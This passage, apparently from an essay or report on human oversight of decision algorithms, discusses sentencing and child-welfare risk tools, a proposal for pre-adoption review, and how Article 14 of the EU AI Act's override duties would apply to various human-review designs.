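These cases help less with the second step. In Wisconsin, the judge protected some defendants from unnecessarily harsh recommendations, but she would have made about as many errors without seeing the recommendations at all. The county could have avoided the bad recommendations by not buying the tool. Correcting an algorithm's mistakes is a reason to allow overrides, but it doesn't justify keeping the algorithm.

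Green proposes "institutional oversight" of algorithms and doesn't want governments to let them decide alone. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The agency should not use it without good evidence that it improves people's decisions, a standard Dane County would have trouble meeting on the results so far.

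A review before adoption can't catch everything. The Allegheny tool's database fault appeared after the county had started using it, and no written justification would have revealed it in advance. Hotline workers could respond to a suspicious score on the day of the call, but they could correct only the cases they handled, and someone still had to find and repair the fault. An agency therefore needs people who can reject a wrong score and a separate way to find out why the scores are wrong.

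Green's standard also raises a practical problem, because an agency may need to use an algorithm to learn whether its staff can oversee it. An agency could address this by showing the advice in a random share of cases, as the Wisconsin trial did, and comparing the results before deciding whether to adopt the tool.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

According to Yang and colleagues, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain tools for courts, schools, hiring, public benefits and credit checks on individuals. It does not include a shop's sales forecasts, and it might not include a loan to a company like the bakery.

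Under the text adopted in 2024, the company that supplies a high-risk system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, design it so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of the risk of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. To the same extent, the design must let them decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

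These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit checks, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The next table applies the wording of Article 14 to designs from experiments and real workplaces, as if each were a high-risk system in the EU. The results are interpretations of the text, and a regulator might judge a borderline design differently.

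| Design | Would it satisfy the duty to allow overrides? |
|---|---|
| The person must use the model's forecast unchanged | No |
| The person can change the forecast by only a few points | Probably not, unless she can also set it aside completely |
| The person hands a case to the model without seeing its answer | Not unless someone can review and reverse the result |
| The system sends a refusal at six o'clock unless someone stops it | Only if staff have time to stop it or can withdraw the refusal |
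| An override needs a supervisor's approval | Probably, if the supervisor is available and free to agree |
| The person sees the advice first and can reject it with one click | Yes |
| The person records a judgment before seeing the advice | Yes, if she can still reject the advice afterwards |

The last two designs would both satisfy the duty to allow overrides, although judging first protected Yan's trainee teachers far better against misleading advice. The duty on automation bias doesn't clearly favour one design over the other either. It requires the supplier to help people stay aware of the bias, and a supplier might argue that training or an on-screen warning is enough. But many of Vicente and Matute's participants copied an AI's mistakes even though they had noticed that it made errors.

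The mid-Atlantic bail system would probably satisfy much of Article 14. Its judges had training in how the scores worked, could see the facts behind them and could reject any recommendation. About nine in ten judges still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.
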